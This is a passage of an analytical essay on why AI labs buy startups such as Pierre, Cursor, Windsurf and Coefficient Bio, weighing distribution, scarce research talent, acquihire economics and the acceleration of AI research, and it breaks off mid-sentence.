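Pierre's paid service, Code Storage, keeps very large numbers of small repositories for outside customers, whereas Pando serves OpenAI's own engineers, who share one enormous repository. One Code Storage customer is Lovable, whose users describe a website in words and have AI build it. *GitHub不堪重负！* (听雨, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, cites figures from Pierre showing that Lovable was creating more than 8 million repositories a week in August, with peaks of 250 a second. That averages about 13 a second, so the service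 has to handle surges of nearly twenty times the average. *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Code Storage cut the time Lovable needed to retrieve code by about 70%.

OpenAI plans to bring Code Storage's features into Codex. Codex users could then have agents write code, review the changes and store the result without leaving the product. Many now store their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns and which had two faults the day before the Pierre announcement. Owning Code Storage would give OpenAI control over the storage step.

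The purchase also brings in Pierre's small team, which designed the libraries and the Code Storage interface. In the announcement, OpenAI said it wanted to "set the standard for modern software development" with that team (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company*, 2026).

Speed is a weaker reason for buying Pierre. The deal still needed regulatory approval, and the integration with Codex will start only after that. OpenAI built Pando in ten weeks, and at that pace it could have built another system by mid-January 2027, ten weeks after the announcement. It might also have extended Pando, which OpenNET reports it is considering opening to outside users. But Pando's ten weeks may be a poor guide, because a service for customers has to do more than a system for OpenAI's own staff to keep users' data separate, handle billing and support, and withstand deliberate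 abuse.

### If AI writes the code, why buy software?

Labs whose models write most of their code should be able to build ordinary software quickly, and Pando is not the only example. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building a product without writing any code by hand. The team estimated that this took about a tenth of the usual time. Brian Yang of OpenAI told a conference in November that Codex agents had written all the code for advertising in ChatGPT. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes that project as a $100 million product built in six weeks.

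Anthropic went further than OpenAI and replaced Git altogether. The number of code changes it merged each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September. Seven people built its own system, Scion, and the whole move took five months, according to *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026). Cursor built a Git hosting service too. All three companies built such systems in a single year, but only OpenAI also bought one.

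These cases weaken any claim that code storage was beyond the labs' abilities. Pierre Computer Company, which had a service to sell, made a similar claim on its website, that Git is hard to operate at scale and very few teams have the expertise. Vicent Martí of Cursor, which was building its own system, is a more independent source, and he also calls hosting Git "an incredibly hard thing to do" in *Git at any scale* (Martí, 2026).

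Both can be right if the main difficulty is knowing what to build. Taylor Blau, who co-wrote OpenAI's account of Pando, and Martí had both worked on Git for years at GitHub. Such people know which guarantees users will miss, and much of that knowledge comes from experience and is hard to write down. Agents can implement a good design quickly, but a lab still needs someone to choose it. OpenAI had that knowledge for its own repository and could buy Pierre's experience with outside customers.

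Bun is a similar example. In July 2026, Willison described an ambitious project that Sumner had carried out with many agents working in parallel. At Anthropic's public prices, the tokens would have cost about $165,000. That is very little for a large piece of software, which supports the objection. But Sumner, who directed the agents, had created Bun, and another lab with the same budget would not have had his understanding of it.

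Maintenance is another reason to buy. Software with millions of users needs security fixes, user support and updates whenever other programs change. AI can do more and more of this work, but someone still has to check the results. Yang's talk listed low-quality code, or "slop", and unsafe actions by agents among the ways such projects fail, and recommended several layers of testing. A lab that buys a popular tool gets a team already doing all of this work, which the lab would have to take on itself if it built its own copy.

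AI coding also means that labs need more supporting software. Anthropic wrote that the systems for storing, assembling and testing code, which were designed for the speed of human programmers, had replaced coding as the limit on its engineering and research. Every time Anthropic removed one obstacle, it produced more code and soon ran into the next. Even cheap projects to build the supporting software compete for the few engineers who can direct them.

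Still, the objection is partly right. A startup is in a weak position if all it offers is code that a lab's agents could reproduce in ten weeks. It is unclear whether prices have fallen, because the terms of the Bun, Astral and Pierre deals are all undisclosed.

### Which purchases affect what a model can do

Most of these technologies improve a product built around a model. If Anthropic stopped using Bun, Claude Code might run badly, but the Claude model would be as capable as before.

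OpenAI also bought Ona, which provides secure cloud computers where Codex agents can work for hours or days, to let customers hand over longer tasks. Another purchase, Neptune, makes software that tracks a model's progress during training. OpenAI (2025) said that it would strengthen the tools behind its frontier research, and that it and Neptune had already been developing tools together.

| Technology | What it improves | Effect on model capability |
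|---|---|---|
| Bun | Speed and reliability of Claude Code | None directly |
| Opaque | Protection of data that customers give to AI | None directly |
| Pierre | Storing and reviewing code in Codex | None directly |
| Ona | Length of the tasks that agents can carry out | None on the model, but agents can finish more |
| Groq | Speed of answers | More reasoning in the same time |
| Neptune | Researchers' view of a training run | Possible gains through better research |
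| Decart (not bought) | Work done by each chip | More training for the same money |

The effect of Groq's chips depends on how people use them. Many models give better answers when they write out more intermediate reasoning first, so a faster chip lets them give a better answer in the same amount of time. But Nvidia sells its products to competing labs, so a faster Nvidia system would not put any one of them ahead for long.

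Developer tools can also help a lab indirectly by speeding up the research that leads to its next model. Anthropic's account of Scion suggests that they do, since slow code storage had been holding up its researchers as well as its product engineers. But Anthropic and OpenAI both built their own solutions to that problem. Decart's software would have affected training costs more directly than anything Anthropic bought, and Anthropic decided not to buy it.

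## The view that labs buy customers and ways to reach them

When several labs offer models of similar quality, customers have little reason to pay extra for any one of them. A lab may then gain more from reaching customers first, or from selling them a product they are slow to give up, than from slightly improving its model. On this view, labs buy companies for their distribution, meaning ways of reaching users such as existing customers, default placement, sales staff and installed products.

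The best models drew closer together in mid-2026. The Intelligence Index, a common yardstick compiled by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines the results of many tests into a single score. In early June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50. By July 17, six labs had one, and the top three models, each from a different lab, scored within three points of one another, according to the firm's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Prices fell too. One of the index's tasks cost $2.75 with the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored one point less.

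Similar totals can hide large differences, though. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares a later SpaceX model with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On one software engineering test, Grok 4.7, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 70% and 73%. On a test of legal work, Grok 4.7 scored 19.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.5%. Cursor helped train Grok 4.7, so its choice of tests may favour that model. Still, a law firm would have a reason to prefer one of these models, even if a programmer might switch between them without noticing much.

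Labs are spending more to win customers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's sales and marketing costs rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure was about 44% of that year's revenue of roughly $13.1 billion. A lab that already pays this much to attract customers may find it cheaper to buy a company that has them.

### Complementary assets as the moat

In the academic paper *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue that models themselves offer little lasting protection from competitors. They build on Teece's argument about complementary assets, and they wrote when GPT-4 was among the best models.

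They first ask whether AI developers can stop others from copying what they know. Patents help little, partly because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models. Secrecy and practical know-how work better for a time, but engineers change jobs and models leak. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began letting researchers apply for access to its Llama model, someone put the model's parameters online. By the end of that year, startups and academic groups had built 30% of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

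If copying was possible and the leaders still kept their customers, something else must have protected them. Azoulay and colleagues name six complementary assets:

- computing capacity
- the ability to run a model for large numbers of users
- safety procedures
- benchmarks
- training data that is not public
- data network effects, in which people's use of a model produces information that improves it and so attracts more users

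They predict that a few established companies will use these assets to keep control of the core models. Newcomers will mostly build applications that depend on those models, much as app developers depend on Apple's and Google's phones.

The paper supports only part of the view that labs buy customers. Customer lists and sales staff aren't among the six assets, although the discussion of running models covers browsers and messaging apps whose owners could make their own model the default. Computing comes first on the list, but labs mostly rent or build it. Usage data is the one of the six that a lab is most likely to get by buying an application.

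The prediction that the frontier would be closed has also held up less well than the argument behind it. The six labs above 50 in July 2026 included Moonshot AI and Z AI, two Chinese developers far smaller than Google or Meta. Azoulay and colleagues allowed for this possibility, citing the economist Joshua Gans. They wrote that the decisive complementary assets might not have appeared yet, in which case new companies could come to control them.

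### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

Cursor's history fits the part of the prediction about applications. The company, legally named Anysphere, makes a code editor that lets agents write, edit and review software. The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* recounts that Cursor sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models long before it developed its own. Those two labs then released Claude Code and Codex, which compete directly with Cursor.

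In April 2026, Cursor and SpaceX signed two agreements. SpaceX would supply Cursor with computing capacity, and the two would work together on models. SpaceX also gained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If it gave up the option, it would owe Cursor $10 billion (a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services), according to the prospectus for SpaceX's stock-market listing.

These terms made the purchase look cheaper than its headline price. SpaceX would have to pay $10 billion even if it walked away, so buying Cursor cost it an extra $50 billion. It could also pay for the purchase in shares, but after the listing it would owe the $10 billion in cash. SpaceX signed a binding merger agreement on June 16, days after the listing, and completed the deal on August 14. In *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, Nordqvist (2026) calculates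 that the shares issued for Cursor's stock and vested staff awards came to about 3% of SpaceX's total shares.

Cursor and SpaceX each had what the other needed. Cursor wanted to train larger models of its own but wrote in April that it had been "bottlenecked by compute". It had built its first coding model by adapting an open-weight model. Kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026) argued that matching the best labs would cost billions of dollars, and that Cursor might not be able to get the chips.

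SpaceX had spare chips but lacked business customers for Grok. It had recently agreed to lease computing capacity worth about $26 billion a year to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX to buy AI coding startup Cursor for US$60 billion* (Sophia and Soni, 2026). SpaceX's models were weak at writing code, and the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz put their weekly usage in April at 90% below its peak and less than a hundredth of Anthropic's.

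SpaceX already had a large audience of its own. About 550 million people a month used Grok or X, its social network, but only about 117 million used Grok's AI features. That audience had not made Grok a leading product, and people who read posts on X are not necessarily looking for a coding tool. Cursor had a more suitable audience, with users who all wrote software and whom Tunguz numbered in the millions. SpaceX said in the prospectus that it was working with Cursor because records of developers' requests, corrections and design decisions could improve Grok, and because Cursor's editor would put SpaceX's models into developers' daily work.

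### What $60 billion bought

Cursor had about $2.6 billion in annualised revenue from businesses when the merger was signed, according to Soni and Sophia (2026), in *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*. Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. The price was therefore:

$60 billion ÷ $2.6 billion ≈ 23 times annualised business revenue

The revenue multiple depends on which revenue one counts, and when. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), an analyst note from April, used $2 billion and got a multiple of 30, while Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* used $4 billion and got 15. The $2.6 billion figure excludes individual subscribers, which may explain part of the gap between it and Sacra's $4 billion.

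Investors had reportedly been discussing a funding round that valued Cursor at $50 billion. If they would have paid that, SpaceX's premium was $10 billion, or 20%. Most of the price would then reflect Cursor's prospects as a business under any owner. The premium would cover whatever was worth more to SpaceX than to an ordinary investor, including the training data and a use for SpaceX's chips.

Cursor's revenue is a poor guide to its profit, because it was losing money on its sales. Sacra put its gross margin at about minus 20%, so Cursor spent about $1.20 serving customers for every dollar they paid. This is partly because Cursor relies on models from suppliers that also compete with it. For example, if a subscriber pays $100 a month and uses models that cost Cursor $120, Cursor loses $20. If the supplier spends only $60 to run those models, it can sell its own coding tool for the same $100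 and make $40.

If SpaceX could serve the same subscriber with Grok for $60, it would make the $40 itself. Cursor would break even once a third of its use had moved to Grok, because each $40 gained would cover two losses of $20. On $4 billion of annual revenue, a complete switch would turn an $800 million loss into a $1.6 billion gross profit. These costs are invented, apart from the margin, but they show why Cursor could be worth more to a company with its own model and chips.

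Cursor's revenue also made SpaceX's AI business much larger. Sacra estimated Grok's AI revenue at about $500 million, an eighth of Cursor's. By contrast, Google had hired Windsurf's leaders a year earlier without taking on its customers.

### Grok 4.5

On July 8, 2026, SpaceX and Cursor released Grok 4.5, a model they had trained together. The training data included trillions of tokens recording how Cursor's users and agents worked with code, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Such records can include which changes a programmer accepted, which failed a test and what the agent tried next, while published code usually contains only the finished result.

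Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, 16 points more than Grok 4.3. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) ranked it behind Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 76 on a separate index of coding agents, level with GPT-5.5 and just below Fable 5. It cost about $2.50 per coding task, against $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5. SpaceX had therefore become competitive in coding, where Grok had been weakest.

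Cursor's data may account for only part of Grok 4.5's performance. SpaceX also made the model three times as large as its predecessor, with 1.5 trillion parameters, and the two companies trained it on difficult problems that agents had helped construct. Measuring the data's contribution would require training a second model in the same way without the data. Cursor left its own benchmark out of the published results because an old copy of its code had accidentally ended up in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage.

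Grok 4.5 came out more than five weeks before the purchase closed, so SpaceX got Cursor's data and help with training through the April partnership. Cursor may have shared more because it expected the sale to go through, but the joint model is still weak evidence that SpaceX had to buy Cursor to get the data. Ownership gave SpaceX more control over customers. It can now decide which models Cursor promotes, and it keeps any profit from moving users to Grok.

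The model held its high rank only briefly, and by July 17 two models from OpenAI and one from Moonshot AI had overtaken it. Its successor, Grok 4.6, scored 61 in August, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind two Claude models, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) listed SpaceX and Meta among the companies closing the gap on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Will the customers stay?

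A customer base is a poor moat if customers leave as soon as a better model appears. The collapse in Grok's usage before the Cursor deal suggests that many do. Fortune similarly argued that OpenAI would struggle to cut its research spending because it needs better models to keep its customers. If that is right, distribution helps a lab earn money from a good model but can't make up for a bad one.

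People may be more loyal to an application than to a model. A developer can switch models inside Cursor and keep the same editor, settings and habits. Leaving Cursor would be even harder for a company that has trained hundreds of programmers to use it. Owning the application could therefore protect SpaceX from some of the switching that hurt Grok.

But Cursor appealed to customers partly because it offered models from many labs. Futurum Group's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026) warned in April that business customers could no longer assume Cursor would stay neutral among labs and faced about six months of uncertainty. Nordqvist noted that when the deal closed, the companies had not disclosed whether Cursor would keep the same access to rival models.

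If SpaceX removes Claude and GPT from Cursor, developers who prefer those models can move to Claude Code or Codex, but if it keeps them, it goes on paying competitors that could raise their prices or stop supplying their models. A strong Grok would make this tradeoff easier because developers would choose it without pressure. The value of Cursor's customers to SpaceX therefore depends on how good Grok is, which weakens the claim that labs buy customers because models no longer matter.

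### Engineers who put the model to work

Labs are also buying firms that install AI for other companies. OpenAI's deployment arm bought Northslope, and Anthropic's counterpart, a $1.5 billion venture called Ode, has bought Fractional AI and Casper Studios.

For example, when an insurance company wants AI to help with claims, the engineers sit with the claims staff to find out which steps take the most time. They connect the model to the insurer's records and limit what it can read or change. They collect several hundred old claims with known outcomes and measure how often the model handles them correctly. They agree with the insurer on which decisions still need a person's approval, then run the system alongside the staff and correct its mistakes. When the lab releases a new model, they repeat the tests before switching.

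Many companies can't do this work themselves, however good the model is. Azoulay and colleagues expected that the obstacles to AI in industries such as construction and financial services might be more organisational than technical. If so, a lab can increase its sales by helping customers change how they work.

A lab can also afford projects that an independent consultancy would turn down. Suppose a project costs $1 million in engineers' time and the client will pay only $900,000. A consultancy would lose $100,000. If the client then spends $2 million a year on the lab's models to run the finished system, and half of that is profit, the lab recovers the loss in about five weeks.

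The lab could instead pay outside consultancies a commission for bringing in business, without having to manage their staff. But an independent consultancy can recommend whichever model suits the client best, and it may not tell the lab what it learns about the failures of the lab's model. The lab's own engineers will normally install its model and can report problems directly to the people who train the next one.

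Clients understand this too, and some will want neutral advice. The work may also tie them to the lab less firmly than it seems. Connections to records and approval rules take effort to rebuild, but the insurer can run its old claims through a rival's model and see at once whether that model does better. Growth is also slow, because each new client needs more engineers until AI can do more of the installation. A consultancy consists mostly of its staff, so these purchases fit the view that labs buy people almost as well as they fit this one.

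### io and OpenAI's search for its own device

OpenAI bought io to reach consumers. Jony Ive, formerly Apple's chief designer, had co-founded io to develop new kinds of devices for using AI.

People mostly reach ChatGPT through phones and computers that other companies control. Apple and Google run the two main phone operating systems, and Google has its own model, Gemini. Azoulay and colleagues warned that the owner of a browser or similar product could make its preferred model the default and improve the answers with a user's location or browsing history. A successful device would give OpenAI those advantages, and it would no longer have to rely on a competitor to reach its users.

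However, io had no product on sale when OpenAI bought it, so it had no customers or revenue on which to base a price, unlike Cursor, which already had paying customers when SpaceX took over. OpenAI got a design team and a chance to build distribution later. That chance will be worth something only if many people buy the device and use it for things they now do on a phone.

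## The view that labs buy scarce people

Many deals, like the purchase of io, brought in people whom the buyer could have tried to hire one at a time. A lab might buy a whole company if its people are the hardest thing to find.

The case is strongest for the small group of researchers and engineers who have trained a model at the frontier. They are far scarcer than programmers who can build a product on top of a model, because a full-size training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and only a handful of companies can afford one. People can learn part of the job from small experiments, but some problems appear only at scale. Training can become unstable after weeks of smooth progress, and a change that improved a small model may not help a large one.

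Someone who handles these problems slightly better than others can be worth a great deal, because the improvement applies to so much computing. If Anthropic spends $36 billion a year on computing, a method that saved 1% would be worth about $360 million a year. A one-in-ten chance that a new researcher will find such a method is worth about $36 million in the first year, or less if a colleague would soon have found it anyway.

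Much of what these people know is tacit, meaning they have never written it down and perhaps couldn't. A research paper describes the method that worked, but its researchers also remember the methods that failed and the early signs of failure, and they take those memories to their next employer. Fridman (2026), a law student writing in Chicago's law review, argues that a startup's know-how and business information are its most valuable assets, and that a reverse acquihire transfers them. The investment firm Heavybit goes further in *The Acqui-Hire Is No Longer a Distress Sale*, predicting that a startup's code will have little value of its own once a few good engineers can rebuild it with AI.

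### Why a team can be worth more than its members

People who have worked together for years know one another's strengths and have divided the work accordingly. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, cites studies of startup founders and of inventors who patent together, which found that when a group unexpectedly lost a member, the rest did markedly worse for a long time. Kim adds that outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what. A lab that picks individuals from a successful team may therefore pick the wrong ones. Buying the whole team avoids that mistake but also brings in the weaker members.

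To see how large the effect can be, suppose a training run needs five people and fails if any of them makes a serious mistake. Say an expert avoids such mistakes 90% of the time and an ordinary engineer 70% of the time.

| Team | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Five ordinary engineers | 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% |
| One expert, four ordinary engineers | 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 22% |
| Five experts | 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% |

Sending five experts to five different ordinary teams adds just under 5 percentage points to each team's chances, or 24 points in total. Putting all five on one team adds 42 points. A lab that can get the whole group should therefore pay more for it than five labs would pay in total for one member each.

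Sawicki's *Buying Teams* similarly explains acquihires with the theory of team production, which deals with work people do jointly. But a company can hire a team without buying its employer, as investment banks have long done by hiring whole groups of analysts away from one another. The value of a team therefore explains why a lab wants everyone on it, but not why the lab pays their employer.

### Why labs don't simply make job offers

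Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, asked why companies buy startups to get their engineers when California generally lets employees leave for a competitor and its courts rarely enforce contracts that forbid it. Fortune (2012) described the two law professors' work as apparently the first academic paper on the subject. After interviewing entrepreneurs, investors, buyers' representatives and lawyers, Coyle and Polsky concluded that the main reason is social. Engineers who walk out on their investors break a Silicon Valley norm, which may hurt them later, for instance when they want money for another startup. Tax rules and the psychology of gains and losses also make a purchase cost the parties less, or seem to cost less.

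Buying a team also has practical advantages over hiring its engineers separately. A buyer can settle terms with a few founders and investors in days, whereas separate offers to dozens of engineers give rivals time to make counteroffers. A startup that loses its engineers might also sue over trade secrets, and a licence or an agreement not to sue, like the one Microsoft bought from Inflection, removes that risk.

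Hiring scarce people directly also makes pay harder to justify. If a lab offered one new engineer a $50 million salary, colleagues doing similar work would want to know why they earned less. If the lab instead pays the $50 million for the engineer's shares in a startup, it can point to the shares as the reason. This may not satisfy everyone, since colleagues can work out that founding a startup and selling it to the lab pays better than staying.

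Investors usually want a share of the money. Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule for dividing the price between investors and engineers, but predicted that investors would come to expect at least their money back. Inflection's deal fits that prediction. According to Heavybit, investors have since begun adding tighter contract terms on technology licences and on founders who leave for a buyer, which makes it harder to do a deal without their consent.

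These motives make it harder to value people by the price of a deal. Some of the money goes to investors or buys protection from lawsuits, so the price can far exceed what the buyer thinks the staff are worth.

### How Google and Cognition divided Windsurf

Windsurf comes closest to a natural experiment, because one company hired its leaders and another bought its business. OpenAI's $3 billion bid, reported in April 2025, was for the whole company. After that bid lapsed, Fortune (2025) reported on July 11 that Google was hiring Windsurf's leaders. Three days later, Cognition, which makes its own AI coding agent, agreed to buy the rest of the company.

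| | Google | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| People | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of staff | Most of the roughly 250 employees |
| Technology | Non-exclusive licence | Ownership, subject to Google's licence |
| Product, brand and customers | None | All |
| Price | About $2.4 billion, reported | Undisclosed |

Google's choices fit the view that it wanted people. It took no stake in Windsurf, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025), and it did not take over the customers. Google welcomed "some top AI coding talent" to its DeepMind unit in a statement to Fortune. The technology may also have mattered, but Google accepted a non-exclusive licence to it, and several companies had already built code editors.

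Google paid $2.4 billion for Windsurf's leaders and a licence, which was 80% of the $3 billion OpenAI had bid for the whole company. On the simplest reading, the product, brand, customers and most of the staff were worth only the remaining $600 million.

That reading probably gives the leaders too much credit. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent* notes that Google's $2.4 billion includes several years of pay for the people it hired. OpenAI would have had to pay its new staff on top of its $3 billion bid. Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition* reports that Google's money was split about equally, with $1.2 billion for pay and $1.2 billion for Windsurf's investors. If so, pay alone came to 40% of OpenAI's bid. The investors' half paid for the licence and their cooperation, and Google might not have got the people without paying it. A reasonable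 but rough range for the leaders' share is therefore 40% to 80%.

The two bidders also wanted different things. Google may have valued Mohan more or less than OpenAI did, and OpenAI's $3 billion bid never led to a sale. Knowing Cognition's price would help, but it would understate what the business had been worth a week earlier, because Cognition bought it over a weekend, just after the company had lost its leaders. If Cognition paid more than $600 million, the two deals together brought in more than OpenAI had offered for the whole company.

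Windsurf's investors had put in $243 million and, on Sacra's figures, received about five times that. Reuters reported that the company's last valuation, a year earlier, was $1.25 billion. Microsoft, by contrast, paid $650 million for Inflection, less than half of the $1.5 billion Inflection had raised. Heavybit therefore treats the Inflection deal as a soft landing for a struggling business and calls Windsurf a purchase of "team + tech".

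### Price per employee

Dividing a deal's price by the number of staff gives another rough measure.

| Deal | Price | Staff | Price per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Bio, bought by Anthropic | About $400m in shares, reported | 6 to 9 | $44m to $67m |
| Windsurf, OpenAI's failed bid | About $3bn, reported | About 250 | $12m |
| Stainless, bought by Anthropic | Over $300m, reported | 49 | Over $6m |
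| Vercept, bought by Anthropic | Unknown | 9 | Unknown |

Coefficient Bio is the clearest case of a lab paying for people, because there was little else to buy. *Anthropic Acquired Coefficient Bio In A $400 Million Deal (Report)* (Chowdhry) describes a company less than a year old with fewer than ten employees and no publicly known product or revenue. Some of its founders had worked on computational drug discovery at Genentech, a biotech company. The team was to join Anthropic's healthcare and life sciences group, according to *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* (Muppidi and Palazzolo, 2026). Coefficient may still have had unpublished models or data that Anthropic wanted.

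The $400 million price in the table is less certain than it looks. Several outlets reported it, but neither company had answered requests for confirmation when Fierce Biotech published *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*. Staff in such deals often receive their shares over several years, and only if they stay, so part of the price may be pay for future work.

The Vercept deal was an ordinary acquihire and would have made a good comparison, but its price is missing. The gap between Coefficient and Stainless is more striking because Stainless had a working product with customers, which should have raised its price per employee.

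Some pay offers to individuals have been higher. In 2025, the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines, that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that account. Deitke's package is about $62 million a year, roughly what Anthropic paid per Coefficient employee. By that standard Anthropic's purchase was not extravagant, though the Coefficient figure is an average across all staff, while Meta chose people individually.

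Ordinary AI skills earn far less than this. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) cites an estimate that AI skills raise wages by about 23%, which would add $46,000 to a $200,000 salary. Employers can evidently find people who work with AI. Labs pay the extreme prices for only a few individuals, which fits the narrow version of the scarcity claim and would be hard to explain if labs were simply short of engineers.

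High offers show only that the buyers had a lot of money and believed these people were scarce. A lab that hires a star for $250 million can't count on keeping that person's knowledge, because the law that lets Google recruit from Windsurf also lets OpenAI recruit from Google.

### How long acquired staff stay

Unlike patents or customer contracts, employees can resign. Kim measured how often acquired employees do so, using US Census records that link workers to employers. The study covers about 3,700 high-tech startups under ten years old that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. It compares 230,000 of their employees with 1.6 million regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year. Kim matched the two groups on earnings, age and gender, and counted only acquired workers who stayed at least two quarters, so that immediate dismissals would not distort the result.

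In the year after the acquisition year, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap then narrowed. Over three years, acquired workers were about 15% more likely to have left.

Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their new employer, while most acquired workers learn of the sale after the founders and investors have agreed to it. To test this, Kim looked at where each company's former employees had gone in earlier years. If people who left the startup tended to join other startups, and people who left the buyer tended to join established firms, the two workplaces probably differed. Acquired workers left more often when there was such a mismatch. It made almost no difference among ordinary hires, presumably because they had known what kind of workplace they were joining.

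The best-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave, starting in the second year. Kim suggests they may have waited for their first shares. For a lab that wants talent, these are the most costly departures. If a lab pays $400 million for nine people and three leave within a year, the six who remain have cost it about $67 million each instead of $44 million, less the value of any shares the others gave up.

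The data don't separate resignations from dismissals, so some of the departures could be dismissals. If buyers had wanted only the technology, they would probably have dismissed more people at startups that held patents. Kim found no meaningful difference in departures between startups with and without patents.

The study applies only loosely to AI deals. It ends well before the current boom, and its main results leave out founders and the earliest employees, who are often the people a lab most wants, though Kim reports that including them gives similar results. Each earlier startup purchase also lowered departures after a badly matched deal by about 0.9 percentage points, so a frequent buyer such as Google may keep more of the people it acquires than the study's average suggests.

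A reverse acquihire also avoids part of the problem Kim describes. Google chose the people it wanted from Windsurf, and they accepted individual offers, much as ordinary hires do. The 250 or so employees who passed to Cognition on July 14 did not choose their new employer. Kim's theory predicts that Google would keep its share of Windsurf's staff more easily than Cognition would, which gives buyers a reason to hire selected people rather than buy the whole company.

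### What happens to scarcity when AI does the research

If AI can do more of a researcher's work, a lab may not need to pay as much for researchers. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

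The estimate rests mainly on an internal index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that share.

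Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. Faster researchers want to run more experiments, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips at the same time, and those chips explain part of the acceleration.

Estimates of how much AI helps each researcher vary even more. Thomas Kwa of METR started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives:

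gain per researcher = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa (2026) settled on about 2.5, because AI may write longer code than people do, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the method. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's later finding. Progress depends on computing as well as researchers' labour, so doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the labour. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold gain per researcher, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra adds that hiring any number of people probably could not have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

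A tenfold gain could make researchers either more valuable or less. Kwa and Tadepalli both use a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If labour grows tenfold and computing stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast, since 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5. If labour grows because AI multiplies what each person does, a researcher who leaves takes away ten people's worth of work, and each researcher adds about 3.5 times as much progress as before. If it grows because AI agents do nine-tenths of the work on their own and would carry on without the researcher, each researcher adds only about a third as much as before (3.5 ÷ 10).

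For the most important work, the evidence so far favours the view that AI multiplies people's efforts. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Kwa quotes Anthropic as writing in April 2026 that the speed-up was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". People who decide which experiments are worth running may therefore have become more valuable, while engineers who mainly carried out other people's plans may have become easier to replace. OpenAI's Pando fits this pattern, since one experienced engineer designed the system and agents wrote it.

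If AI multiplies people's output, the same team is also worth more to a lab with better internal models. A lab that has fallen behind could outbid the leader for a team and still get less research out of it than the leader would have.

This balance may change before the contracts end. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Share awards for acquired staff typically take three or four years to pay out in full. A lab that buys a team at the end of 2026 is therefore paying for research judgement it expects to need in 2029 or 2030, by which time its own models may supply much of it.

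## The view that labs buy to keep assets from rivals

A lab can profit from buying a startup even if it makes little use of what it bought. The purchase can keep the startup's staff or software from a rival that would have used them well. It can also stop the startup from competing with the lab for the same engineers. Economists have built a formal model of each motive, and in both models a purchase made only to hire people can do harm.

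### Buying the other employer

Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, ask, as Coyle and Polsky do, why a company would pay a startup's owners when it could simply offer the staff jobs. They argue that the company gains monopsony power, a buyer's power to hold down a price or wage because sellers have few other buyers. Once a lab owns a startup, the two no longer bid against each other for the engineers.

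The basic model has one startup, one engineer and one lab, and makes four assumptions:

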